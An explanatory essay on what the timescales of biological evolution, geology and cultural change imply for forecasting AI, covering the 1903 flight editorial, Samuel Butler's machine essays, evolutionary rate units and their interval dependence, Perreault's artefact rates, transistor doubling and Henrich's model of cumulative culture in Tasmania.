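# Timescales of technological change, biological evolution and geology, and what they imply for forecasting AI

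## What does it mean to forecast AI in decades or in millennia?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) try to say when machines will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to reach it by a given year. Their answers have differed enormously, partly because they start from different periods of the past. Some look at the last few years of computing, others at the economy since farming began, and others at the hundreds of millions of years in which natural selection produced brains. Forecasters who take the slow evolution of brains as a guide tend to think in much longer spans than those who watch computers, who tend to think in years.

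The disagreement predates computers. Writers in 1863 and 1903 compared the progress of machines with that of living things and drew opposite conclusions.

On 9 October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial estimated that mathematicians and mechanics, working together without a break, might produce a real flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". Two days earlier, a crewed aircraft built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River straight after launch, which did not surprise the editorial's writer. *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years* (Funnell, 2025) quotes the reasoning behind the estimate, which supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become a good flier and a bird with no wings needed ten thousand. The estimate also assumed that the mathematicians and mechanics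 could first get round the poor strength of inorganic materials for their weight.

Oddly, both the low and high estimates for the machine are a thousand times those for the bird. The writer offered no evidence for the bird's thousand years, and little for the factor of a thousand beyond the remark about materials. The tone is mocking, so the writer probably didn't intend the figures as a careful estimate. The writer still had a real argument, that nature took a long time to develop flight and engineers are worse placed than nature, so a flying machine must be very far off.

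Orville Wright flew sixty-nine days later, on 17 December. According to the National Park Service, that first flight covered 120 feet in 12 seconds. Wilbur Wright made the last flight of the day, 852 feet in 59 seconds. In the Park Service's account, *1903-The First Flight*, their success looks much less sudden than the dates suggest. The brothers had been experimenting since 1899. They had made over a thousand glides, which taught them to control an aircraft, and had used wind tunnel measurements to design an efficient propeller. Petrol engines had only recently become good enough for the job, and the brothers built their own. It could be weaker than Langley's because their wings and propellers needed little power.

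Many people around 1900 were very confident that aeroplanes were bound to come, according to the historian Roger Bilstein, whose work a University of Houston series on the history of machines draws on. Balloons had carried people since the eighteenth century, dirigibles had flown since 1852, and the glider experiments of Otto Lilienthal and Octave Chanute were well known. Some people remained sceptical, and in 1904 the magazine *Puck* was still joking that aeroplanes would go up when someone repealed the law of gravity.

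Samuel Butler, an English writer, had made the same comparison forty years before the editorial and reached the opposite conclusion. He spent four years in New Zealand and, according to the history chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, got hold of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 he published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In it he traced all machinery back to the lever, as a biologist might trace animals back to a simple ancestor, and compared the lever with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He wrote that machines had advanced with "gigantic strides", while animals and plants had advanced slowly. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, and Butler thought this did for machines what natural selection does for living things. He also wrote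 that people were giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which would one day be to machines what intellect is to humans, and he concluded that humans were building their own successors.

Butler acknowledged that machines could not reproduce without people, and he thought the day when they could was very remote. He also set no date for when humans would find themselves the inferior race. He wrote that it would happen "in the course of ages" and that the outcome was only "a question of time".

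He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he gave it to an invented author whose treatise fills the chapter *The Book of the Machines*. This author supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years. By comparison, the advanced machines are creatures of "the last five minutes", and the world may well last another twenty million years. The author fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine, and proposes destroying the more advanced ones while people still can. This is a character speaking in a satire, so the remedy may not be Butler's own. The reasoning about speed, though, is the same as in the letter. It implies which side will win, but nobody can work out a date from it without knowing how far the machines have to go.

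### The scales on one ruler

Most of the dates that matter here are fairly secure. *Age of the Earth*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), puts the planet's age at 4.54 billion years, with an uncertainty of less than 1%, based on lead isotopes in meteorites and very old ores. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) puts our species in Africa more than 300,000 years ago. *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small societies feed themselves, dates the earliest domestic cereals to about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, although people may have cultivated wild cereals well before that.

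The origin of animals is much less settled. The oldest undisputed fossils of animal bodies are 574 million years old, but traces of fats in older rocks suggest that animals were alive before 635 million years ago. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) favours an origin between about 800 and 700 million years ago, based on molecular clocks, which turn genetic differences between living species into elapsed time. The clocks need a maximum age, a date at which animals had not yet appeared, and the result depends heavily on the date chosen. If the maximum is the age of one Chinese fossil bed, the same method gives an origin about 590 million years ago.

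Industrialization has no agreed start date. This section uses 1800 because Max Roser's timeline in *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) is stretched out from that year to fit major inventions that come closer together. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* dates AI research to a summer project that the college hosted in 1956.

The last column of the table shrinks the age of the Earth to one year, so one second stands for about 144 years.

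| Starting point | How long ago | If the Earth's age were one year |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 4.54 billion years | The whole year |
| Animals | About 800–700 million years | About two months |
| *Homo sapiens* | Over 300,000 years | About 35 minutes |
| Farming | About 12,000–11,000 years | Just over a minute |
| Industry | About 225 years | A second and a half |
| AI research | 70 years | Half a second |

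The ruler compares only durations. AI research is very recent on this scale, but the table doesn't show how much changed in any of these periods or how much further AI has to go.

### The forecaster's terms

A *base rate* is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, used as a starting probability. If 30 of a city's last 100 building projects finished late, the base rate of lateness is 30%. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate the rate, in this example the 100 projects. Someone forecasting whether a new hospital will finish late might count only the city's past hospital projects, and could get a very different rate. Often no rule determines which class is right.

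Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from the record of similar cases, while taking the *inside view* means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. In the autumn of 1903, the outside view of the Wright brothers' chances was poor because everyone who had tried powered flight before them had failed. Someone taking the inside view would have been rightly more hopeful after looking at their glides, propeller and engine.

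The inside view can mislead too. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) set out to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. They knew the problems as well as anyone. Their forecast is hard to score because they predicted an advance, not a solution, but it took more than sixty years to build machines that use language fluently.

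*Exponential growth* is growth at a constant percentage rate, like savings at fixed interest. The *doubling time*, which is how long the quantity takes to double, stays constant under exponential growth. For a continuous growth rate *r* it equals ln 2 / *r*, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage. At 2% a year, savings double in about 35 years, and at 7% in about 10.

*Superexponential growth* is growth whose percentage rate itself rises, so that doubling times shrink. A population that took 8 years to double, then 4, then 2, then 1, and so on, would become infinite after 16 years, because 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … adds up to 16. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called *hyperbolic*. It arises when the percentage growth rate is proportional to size, so that d*x*/d*t* = *ax*², whereas exponential growth has d*x*/d*t* = *rx*. No real population or economy can become infinite, so a hyperbolic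 curve must stop being accurate before it reaches that date. Some superexponential curves never reach infinity. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, doubling times keep shrinking but the quantity is finite in every year.

*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. A program that can only play chess is not AGI, even if it beats every human. One that could do the desk work of an accountant, a translator and a chemist would be much closer, and would qualify if it could also do nearly all the other mental work that people do. Forecasters use the term loosely, so two people who give different dates for AGI sometimes disagree only about what the term means.

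### How a long record enters a forecast

A long record can serve as a pace, as a trend or as a count of failed attempts.

A forecaster can use the fossil record as a measure of pace, taking the time a slow process needed to produce something and converting it into a time for engineers. The 1903 editorial is a clear example. In general the forecast is *T* = *k* × *N*, where *N* is the time nature took and *k* is the conversion factor. The choice of *k* largely determines whether the same record yields a forecast of decades or millennia. Natural selection took about 700 million years to get from the first animals to *Homo sapiens*. If engineers work a million times faster than that, they need 700 years, and if they work ten million times faster, they need 70. With the editorial's factor, a thousand times slower, they would need 700 billion years.

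A forecaster can treat the record of past inventions as a trend by checking whether the gaps between them are shrinking. Roser's timeline for Our World in Data begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago. Human ancestors controlled fire about 2.4 million years later. Agriculture, writing and the wheel came several thousand years apart, and after 1800 major inventions followed one another quickly. Only 66 years separate the Wrights' first flight from the Moon landing. A forecaster who extends this pattern expects the next large change soon. Roser suggests that the pattern might continue because intelligence drives invention, so artificial intelligence could squeeze decades of change into a year or less. Butler also projected the progress of machines forward, but he compared two speeds and did not claim that the gaps were shrinking. Forecasting this way requires assuming that the trend will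 continue and knowing where on it the awaited invention lies.

Forecasters can also count past failures. If people have tried to do something for a long time and have always failed, the chance that they succeed next year is probably small. For AI, the count would be seventy years of research without a system that clearly meets the definition of AGI. How small the chance is depends on when the forecaster starts counting and on what counts as an attempt. Funnell traces the dream of flight to Chinese kites of about 400 BCE, which gives some twenty-three centuries of failure before 1903, but the Wrights themselves had been working on it for only four years. *Erewhon* offers an objection to the whole approach. An observer of the young Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have seen no trace of consciousness and might have declared it impossible, yet it came. The objection works against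 a forecast of "never" but has much less force against a forecast that the odds in any one year are low.

These readings can conflict even when forecasters agree on every date in the table. In October 1903, someone could have used the pace of evolution to put flight a million years away, the series of balloons, dirigibles and gliders to expect it soon, or the long list of failures to predict that it wouldn't happen that year. The trend turned out to be the best guide. But this is one case, and people remember it because the editorial was so badly wrong, so it is poor evidence that trends are usually the best guide.

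The answers also differ in kind. A pace or a trend yields a date, while a count yields a probability for each year, and a forecaster who uses all of them has to decide how much weight to give each. A forecast based on pace depends heavily on how fast machines change compared with living things. Butler thought it obvious that machines changed faster, and the editorial's writer assumed that they changed a thousand times more slowly, but neither measured it.

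## Does technology change faster than living things and landscapes?

Butler and the editorial's writer compared speeds without a unit to express them in. Biologists got one in 1949, when the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane suggested the name *darwin* for a change in size by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) per million years. A rate in darwins needs two measurements of the same trait, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the time Δ*t* between them in millions of years:

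rate = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Because it uses logarithms, this unit measures proportional change. A line of mice and a line of elephants that both grow by 10% in a thousand years have the same rate, about 95 darwins. Most comparisons ignore the sign, so shrinking counts the same as growing. Haldane calculated that horses evolved at about 0.04 darwins, or roughly 4% per million years.

Haldane also thought that natural selection works over generations more than over years, and that the variation within a population was a sensible unit of measurement because selection can act only on that variation. The palaeontologist Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, uses a unit based on these ideas, the *haldane*, which is a change of one standard deviation per generation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their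 average. The rate in haldanes is (*ȳ*₂ − *ȳ*₁) / (*s* × *I*), where *ȳ* is the average of the logarithms of the measurements, *s* is their standard deviation and *I* is the number of generations.

Gingerich uses human height as an example. His students were on average about a centimetre taller than his own generation, a difference of 0.005 on the log scale. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the rate is 0.1 haldanes. With twenty-year generations, that is 250 darwins, over six thousand times the rate for horses. Gingerich acknowledges that better food may explain the whole difference. Even if it were evolution, it would not show that people evolve thousands of times faster than horses, because the human rate covers one generation and the horse rate covers 5 to 14 million years.

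### Why rates fall as the interval grows

Measured rates of sediment accumulation also depend on the time interval. In 1981 Peter Sadler compiled nearly 25,000 of these rates, which spanned at least eleven orders of magnitude. Much of the spread arose because average rates were lower over longer intervals. Compaction and measurement error contributed to this pattern, but the main cause was that sediment arrives in bursts. Suppose a flood lays down ten centimetres in a day and nothing more settles there for fifty years. The average rate is 36 metres a year if measured over the day of the flood and 2 millimetres a year if measured over the fifty years, and both figures are correct.

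Sadler estimated how complete a stack of rock is from the ratio of its long-term to short-term deposition rate. If the long-term rate is a tenth of the short-term rate, rock survives from only about a tenth of the time. Recent layers are also easier to date at short intervals, so they can appear to have built up faster than ancient ones even where rivers and seas deposited sediment in the same way throughout.

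In 1983 Gingerich showed that rates of evolution fall in this way too, in both fossils and living animals. In his 2001 survey, studies spanning ten to a hundred generations typically gave rates of 0.1 to 0.01 haldanes, while those spanning a hundred to a million generations gave 0.01 to 0.000001.

Reversals explain much of the fall. If a trait changes by 0.1 standard deviations every generation, always in the same direction, its rate over 64 generations is still 0.1. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the ups and downs partly cancel and the net change typically grows with the square root of time, so the typical rate over 64 generations is 0.1/√64, or 0.0125. If the trait reverses at every step, it never gets more than one step from where it began, so the rate over 64 generations is at most 0.1/64, or about 0.0016. Gingerich writes these cases as *R* = *r* × *I*^−*m*, where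 *R* is the rate over *I* generations and *r* is the rate over one generation. The exponent *m* is 0 for steady change, 0.5 for random change and 1 for constant reversal.

Real measurements mostly have an exponent near 1. Gingerich got 1.02 for a large sample of fossil rates and 1.05 for field and laboratory studies of recent populations. At exactly 1, the amount of change does not depend on the time elapsed. Hansen (2024), in *Three modes of evolution?*, notes that for fossils this means changes over a hundred years are as large as changes over a hundred thousand. On still longer scales the exponent moves towards 0.5. Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, attributes this to a changeable environment. Long-term studies of wild populations show that selection is often strong but keeps changing direction, so a lineage can change quickly with very little net change.

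Limits on body size also lower the average rate of evolution over long periods. The smallest mammals weigh about 3 grams and the largest about 100 tonnes, which Gingerich puts at roughly 100 standard deviations apart. At 0.1 standard deviations per generation, a lineage that kept changing in one direction could cross the whole range in about a thousand generations. Mammals have had some ten million generations since the dinosaurs died out. Even if lineages had started near the middle of the range and changed size at random, they would have spread across it in about 65,000 generations, less than 1% of the time available. After that, they could only vary within the limits, so the average rate fell with every further million years.

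Steady pressure in one direction can keep the rate of change high, at least for a while. D. S. Falconer bred mice in the laboratory for 23 generations, selecting six lines for large size and six for small size and leaving six unselected. In Gingerich's reanalysis, the exponent *m* was 0.84 in the unselected lines, but only 0.24 in the lines bred for large size and 0.15 in those bred for small size. Improving a product steadily in one direction is more like Falconer's breeding than like the weather's effect on island finches. This gives some reason to expect technology's rates to fall less steeply with the interval than nature's.

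### Could the curve be noise?

O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) argue in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates* that measurement error alone would produce the same falling curve. Any measured change is the true change plus some error, and there is no reason to expect the error to grow with the age of the specimens. Dividing by elapsed time to get a rate therefore inflates the error over short intervals. If two measurements of an unchanging bone differ by 1%, the bone appears to evolve at about 10,000 darwins when the measurements are a year apart, 10 darwins when they are a thousand years apart, and 0.01 darwins when they are a million years apart.

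To test the idea, they took five published data sets, split each rate into an amount of change and a time, shuffled the amounts at random and recalculated the rates. The largest set had 5,886 records of body size. A curve fitted to the real rates explained 86.9% of their variation, and a curve fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. Swapping a water flea's change over one summer with the difference between two dinosaurs 98 million years apart would leave the overall curve almost the same.

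This seriously weakens the case for reading a law of evolution off the curve, but it doesn't prove that error is the cause. If a trait really changes but fluctuates within limits, the amount of change is also unrelated to the time elapsed, so shuffling would not change its curve either.

De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reach a similar conclusion but rely less on error to explain it. Rates fall as the interval lengthens unless total change grows at least in proportion to time, and few known processes sustain such growth for long. The authors also found the same decline in 302 records of change within a single generation, mostly in harvested fish, even though such change cannot be evolution from one generation to the next. They report that variation in time intervals alone explained 99.5% of the variation in rate–time relationships across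 six data sets, but only 39% without the body-size data.

Long intervals are less vulnerable, because true differences can eventually exceed the errors. O'Meara and Beaulieu found some signal over long intervals, although they would not draw many biological conclusions from it. They also think comparisons over equal intervals should largely avoid the problem, and cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows throughout and did not find the highest rate in the present. De Lisle and Svensson prefer to plot accumulated change against time instead of dividing by it. Comparisons of technology with nature should use the same interval for both, preferably a long one.

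### Arrowheads, songs and finches

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compares 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in living and fossil animals. The artefact rates came from the archaeological literature, mostly from North America, and covered traits such as the widths of stone points, the thickness of cooking pots, the diameters of clay pipe stems and the depths of pit houses. The animal rates came from earlier compilations and excluded laboratory populations and those that people had disturbed. Perreault used darwins because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations and because it is unclear how long a generation of pots is.

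The plain average rate is 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals, but these averages mix intervals of very different lengths. Perreault therefore fitted a linear mixed model to the logarithms of the rates and intervals. The model has one line for artefacts and another for animals, and each series of measurements can lie above or below its line, so that a study with dozens of rates doesn't dominate the result. Rates fell as the interval Δ*t* grew, in proportion to Δ*t*^−0.60 for artefacts and Δ*t*^−0.79 for animals.

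| Measurement interval | Animals | Artefacts | Ratio of rates | Typical change, animals and artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins | 76,104 darwins | 1 | 1% and 1% |
| One year | 14,707 darwins | 21,989 darwins | 1.5 | 1.5% and 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins | 349 darwins | 5.7 | 6% and 42% |

Artefacts changed 1.5 to nearly 6 times as fast as animals, depending on the interval over which change was measured. The ratio grows by a bit more than half with each tenfold increase in the interval, because change accumulates more over time in artefacts than in animals. Over an interval a thousand times longer, artefacts change about sixteen times as much, but animals only four times as much.

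The thousand-year comparison is much stronger than the one-year comparison. Errors in measuring a few potsherds or beaks could produce a typical one-year change of 1.5% or 2.2%, and if potsherds are the noisier material, errors could also explain the gap between the two rates. They are less likely to produce a 42% change over a thousand years. Errors alone would also make rates fall with an exponent of 1 as the time interval lengthens, much more steeply than the 0.60 that Perreault found for artefacts.

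Perreault also repeated the analysis per generation, counting twenty years as a human generation and leaving out the fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. Artefacts again changed faster over every interval. He thinks his data, if anything, understate how fast culture changes over short intervals, because he used only places where the population seemed continuous. When tools change abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether a people changed its habits or another people moved in, so this restriction could exclude real cases of rapid cultural change.

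Material culture seems to change faster the closer it is to the present. Perreault concludes that this is at least partly because archaeologists can usually date recent objects at shorter intervals than ancient ones, and rates measured over shorter intervals are higher. His data cover the dimensions of objects, so they don't show whether major inventions have become more frequent.

A later study, *The pace of modern culture* (2020) by Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues, seemed to contradict him. It found that four kinds of modern product had changed at about the same pace as animals. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* lists the products as 17,094 songs from the American charts of 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the United States between 1950 and 2010, 2,203 novels published between 1840 and 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles from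 the *British Medical Journal*. The researchers tracked scores of traits, such as loud guitars in songs, wheelbase in cars and the topic of grief in novels, and compared them with well-known field studies of animals, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth.

Leroi's explanation is that fashions fluctuate around an average that moves slowly. Guitar rock, for example, disappears from the charts, then returns a few years later when it sounds fresh again. Reversals also cancel out in evolution, which makes it slower over long intervals. Leroi thinks fashions fluctuate this way because people like moderate novelty.

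Biologists had picked the animals in this comparison hoping to see evolution within decades, and the paper treats them as close to the upper limit of evolutionary speed. Perreault objects in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that they also breed about once a year. He thinks human culture should be compared with a species that has a generation time like ours. If a moth and a song both change by 0.1 standard deviations a year, a mammal that changes by 0.1 standard deviations per twenty-year generation is twenty times slower than either, so by that standard the song is changing very fast.

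Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural objects evolve faster than human biology, but defended the comparison. New songs take about a year to write, record and release, so a song's "generation" is about as long as a moth's. Both positions are reasonable because Perreault asks how much culture speeds up change in a long-lived animal, while Leroi asks whether culture is an unusually fast evolutionary process. A forecaster who wants to convert evolutionary timescales into engineering ones needs something closer to Perreault's comparison, although neither data set includes computers. Leroi told Inside Science that computers would almost certainly prove to evolve very fast.

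### How far culture carried one species

The multiples are much larger when the measure is territory. In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, Perreault (2026) asked how much evolution an ordinary group of mammals would need to occupy as much land as humans do, about 51 million square miles. According to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet*, he combined range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal into genera, families and orders. He then modelled how the size of a group's range relates to the group's age, number of species and spread of body sizes, and used these relationships to estimate all three for a group with a range as large as ours.

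According to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, a lineage that spread over as much land as humans through genetic evolution alone would be about 88 million years old and would have split into some 2,200 species. Humans did it as one species in about 300,000 years, roughly 300 times faster. Grey wolves, the next most widespread species, cover half as much land.

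Perreault attributes the difference to culture. People who moved to the Arctic could sew warm clothes and teach their children to do so, without waiting for thicker fur to evolve. But his calculation measures the whole gap between humans and other mammals, not culture's share of it. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and took no part in the work, agrees that culture was probably a key to human success, but says the cause could instead be cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of these. Perreault counts from the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Counting from the later spread out of Africa would make the multiple considerably larger.

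Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood make a broader claim in a 2025 *BioScience* paper, summarised in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*. They argue that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution, because it often solves a problem before selection can act on it. Glasses correct poor eyesight that selection might once have weeded out, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would otherwise have died. They also argue that the shift is accelerating, since larger and more capable groups adapt faster. The examples are persuasive evidence of the direction of change, but they don't show how fast it is happening. Waring and Wood propose a way to measure this rate and plan to collect the data.

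### People against rivers

Landscapes allow a cruder comparison. Bruce Wilkinson (2005), in *Humans as geologic agents*, used the amount of sedimentary rock in the continents and oceans to estimate that natural erosion lowered the land by an average of a few tens of metres per million years over the past half-billion years. Farming and construction now move enough soil and rock to lower all ice-free land by a few hundred metres per million years, about ten times as fast.

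However, Wilkinson's two rates cover different intervals. His natural rate is an average over 500 million years, while his human rate describes recent practice, which nobody expects to continue for a million years. Averaging over whole continents reduces the problem, since a flood in one valley offsets a quiet year in another, but it doesn't average out slow changes in climate or mountain building.

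In *Humans are the most significant global geomorphological driving force of the 21st century* (2018), Anthony Cooper and colleagues compared present-day flows of material. They estimated that people moved about 316 billion tonnes in 2015, more than 24 times what the world's major rivers carry to the sea in a year. Rivers drop much of their load before they reach the coast, so this ratio overstates how far human earth-moving exceeds total erosion. Still, both estimates have people moving far more material than natural processes do, and a tenfold difference leaves room for considerable error.

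### What a two-year doubling looks like in darwins

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled every two years for decades. Two years are 0.000002 million years, so the rate was ln 2 / 0.000002, or about 350,000 darwins, which is 16 times Perreault's typical one-year rate for artefacts.

The gap widens over longer intervals. Steady doubling has no reversals, so its rate over fifty years is still 350,000 darwins. Perreault's line for artefacts falls to about 2,100 darwins over the same interval, about 160 times lower. The typical artefact dimension changes by about 11% in fifty years, while the doubling quantity grows more than thirty-million-fold.

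The highest rate in Perreault's data is even higher, at 614,969 darwins, for a change in the length of iron and steel arrowheads from Saskatchewan. That is equivalent to doubling every thirteen or fourteen months. Only a brief change can be this fast, because a three-centimetre arrowhead growing at that rate for twenty years would end up more than six kilometres long.

That absurdity points to a problem with comparing transistor counts to arrowhead widths. An arrowhead has to fit a shaft and fly, so its width can vary only within narrow limits, even if arrows get much better. The number of transistors on a chip is a measure of performance that engineers have spent decades trying to raise. It would be fairer to compare the arrowhead's width with the width of a laptop, which has to fit on a lap and has changed little. Transistor counts could be compared more fairly with how far an arrow flies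 or how often a hunter brings home food, but Perreault's data include neither. He says it is unclear whether his findings can be compared with the performance of modern information technology.

Transistor counts also became famous because they grew so fast, whereas Perreault collected changes in whatever dimensions archaeologists had recorded, including many that hardly moved. Anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can make either technology or biology appear faster. A colony of bacteria that doubles every twenty minutes grows at about 18 billion darwins, far faster than transistor counts, but nobody would take this as evidence that biology outpaces engineering. The choice of measure matters even for a single type of object. If arrowheads become larger over time but keep the same shape, their weight changes three times as fast in darwins as their length. Haldanes avoid this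 distortion because the standard deviation of weight is larger in the same proportion, but calculating them requires a generation time.

These comparisons give very different estimates of how long engineers would need to match the 700 million years of evolution between the first animals and *Homo sapiens*. At the ratio of 5.7 for Perreault's artefacts over a thousand years, they would need about 120 million years. At the ratio of 300 from the spread of humans, they would need a little over two million. Dividing the chip's 350,000 darwins by the horses' 0.04 gives a ratio of nearly nine million, which reduces the time to about 80 years. None of the rates used in these ratios measures change in the intelligence of animals or machines.

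## Why did human technology build up slowly and then faster?

A child gets genes from two parents but can learn from anyone. People can also pass on what they learned during their lives, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built at the forge. These advantages help explain why culture changes quickly, but they don't explain technology, because many animals learn from one another and have very few tools. Humans also have *cumulative culture*, which is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations until no one person could have invented it alone.

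People learning to make a stone-tipped spear must copy the method well enough that the next generation doesn't need to invent it again. Then somebody improves the spear by luck or experiment, perhaps with a stronger binding, and others copy the improvement. Researchers call this the "ratchet effect", a term that *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* uses for building on earlier behaviour, strategies or artefacts. People also recombine what they have. The binding that joins a spear's blade to its shaft could later hold an axe head. Recombination can speed up progress, because ten parts make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190. Even if almost all the pairs are useless, the number of useful ones may grow faster than the number of parts.

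A small group can also lose knowledge, because only a few people may know how to make a particular tool and they may die before teaching anyone. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* gives this as one reason why small populations might have fewer tools. Larger groups also contain more potential inventors, and groups that meet can combine their ideas.

### Three million years of stone tools

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, tried to find out when our ancestors began to depend on cumulative culture. They counted the steps, called procedural units, involved in making stone tools. They studied 62 manufacturing sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. To estimate how complex tools can become without cumulative culture, they also counted the steps in tools that chimpanzees and other primates use, in experiments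 where inexperienced people chipped stone, and in random flaking. This baseline ranged from one to six units.

Before 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used two to four units, well within the baseline. They used four to seven between then and 600,000 years ago, and five to eighteen after that, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). So for more than four-fifths of the record, toolmakers did little that an untaught person could not have worked out. Other finds also fit a change around 600,000 years ago. Regular hearths appear in roughly the same period, as do wooden structures that people cut with stone blades fixed to handles.

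The baseline can identify tools too complex for one person to invent, but it can't rule out that earlier toolmakers learned from each other. Wood, hide and rope rarely survive, so the count could miss complex things people made from them. The record also doesn't show why complexity rose. Brains changed over the same period, and Paige and Perreault think that depending on cumulative culture may itself have shaped brain size.

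Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined dated African sites of the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple stone tools, and found no gap long enough to suggest that early humans had lost the craft altogether. If they are right, people copied toolmaking for about a million years and barely improved it. But Oldowan tools fall within Paige and Perreault's baseline, so a group that lost the skill might have reinvented it too quickly to leave a gap.

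### How a large group could learn more than a small one

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, offers a reason why people with the same abilities might accumulate knowledge in one place and lose it in another. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up worse than that person, but occasionally someone makes a lucky mistake or a successful experiment and does better. The next generation then copies the new best person. A large group has more of these lucky learners:

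Δ*z̄* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *z̄* is the group's average skill, and Δ*z̄* is how much it changes in a generation. *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. The most common result of copying falls short of the original by *α*, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. *β* measures how widely the results vary. The number 0.577 is Euler's constant, which appears because Henrich models the results of copying with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

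According to the equation, the group gains skill when the best person's lead over the group's average is larger than the average loss in copying that person. With this distribution, the best of *N* people is on average *β* ln *N* above the group's average, and the average copy is *α* − 0.577*β* below the best person.

Suppose people score points for making fishing nets, with *α* = 7 and *β* = 1. The average learner scores 6.4 points below the person they copy. In a group of 100, the best net-maker is typically 4.6 points above average, so the next generation's average falls by 1.8 points. In a group of 4,000, the best is typically 8.3 points above average, so the next generation's average rises by 1.9 points. Each learner has about one chance in 1,100 of surpassing the best net-maker. The large group can therefore expect three or four such people per generation, and the small group about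 one every eleven generations.

The group's skill holds steady when its size is *N** = e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577), which is about 616 people in this example. For an easier skill with *α* = 4, the threshold is about 31. A group of 100 could therefore get better at easy skills while losing hard ones.

Because of the logarithm, going from 100 people to 1,000 adds as much to each generation's progress as going from a million to ten million. A group that stays the same size and keeps learning the same way improves at a constant rate. For progress to speed up in this model, the group has to grow, make better contact with other groups or get better at copying. Better tools can feed more people, who can then invent more tools. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of long-run growth on that feedback.

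### Tasmania and the islands of Oceania

Henrich built his model to explain the loss of tools in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By Henrich's account, the Tasmanians whom Europeans met had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 4,000 years ago. Bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which could happen under the model if they were easier to learn than bone tools.

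About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that this left about 800 learners for any one skill, excluding children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different skills. He doubts that the climate explains the missing tools, because the peoples of Tierra del Fuego used bows, fishing nets and barbed spears in a similar but colder environment. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north.

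In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) reject both Henrich's model and his Tasmanian example. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. This is a serious problem for Henrich's model, which implies that the hardest skills should disappear first. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that little in the theory depends on Tasmania, and left that case for a separate paper.

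Vaesen and colleagues object to the assumption about copying, citing field studies in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If everyone did only that, group size would make no difference. Henrich's side did defend this assumption, arguing that people learn from their parents first and later copy someone better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa who report learning most skills from a parent, young men also learn from great elephant hunters. Henrich's 2004 paper had already allowed for this. If people copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. With *p* = 0.1, the group gains or loses skill ten times more slowly, but the threshold is the same, so the objection works only if almost nobody learns from experts.

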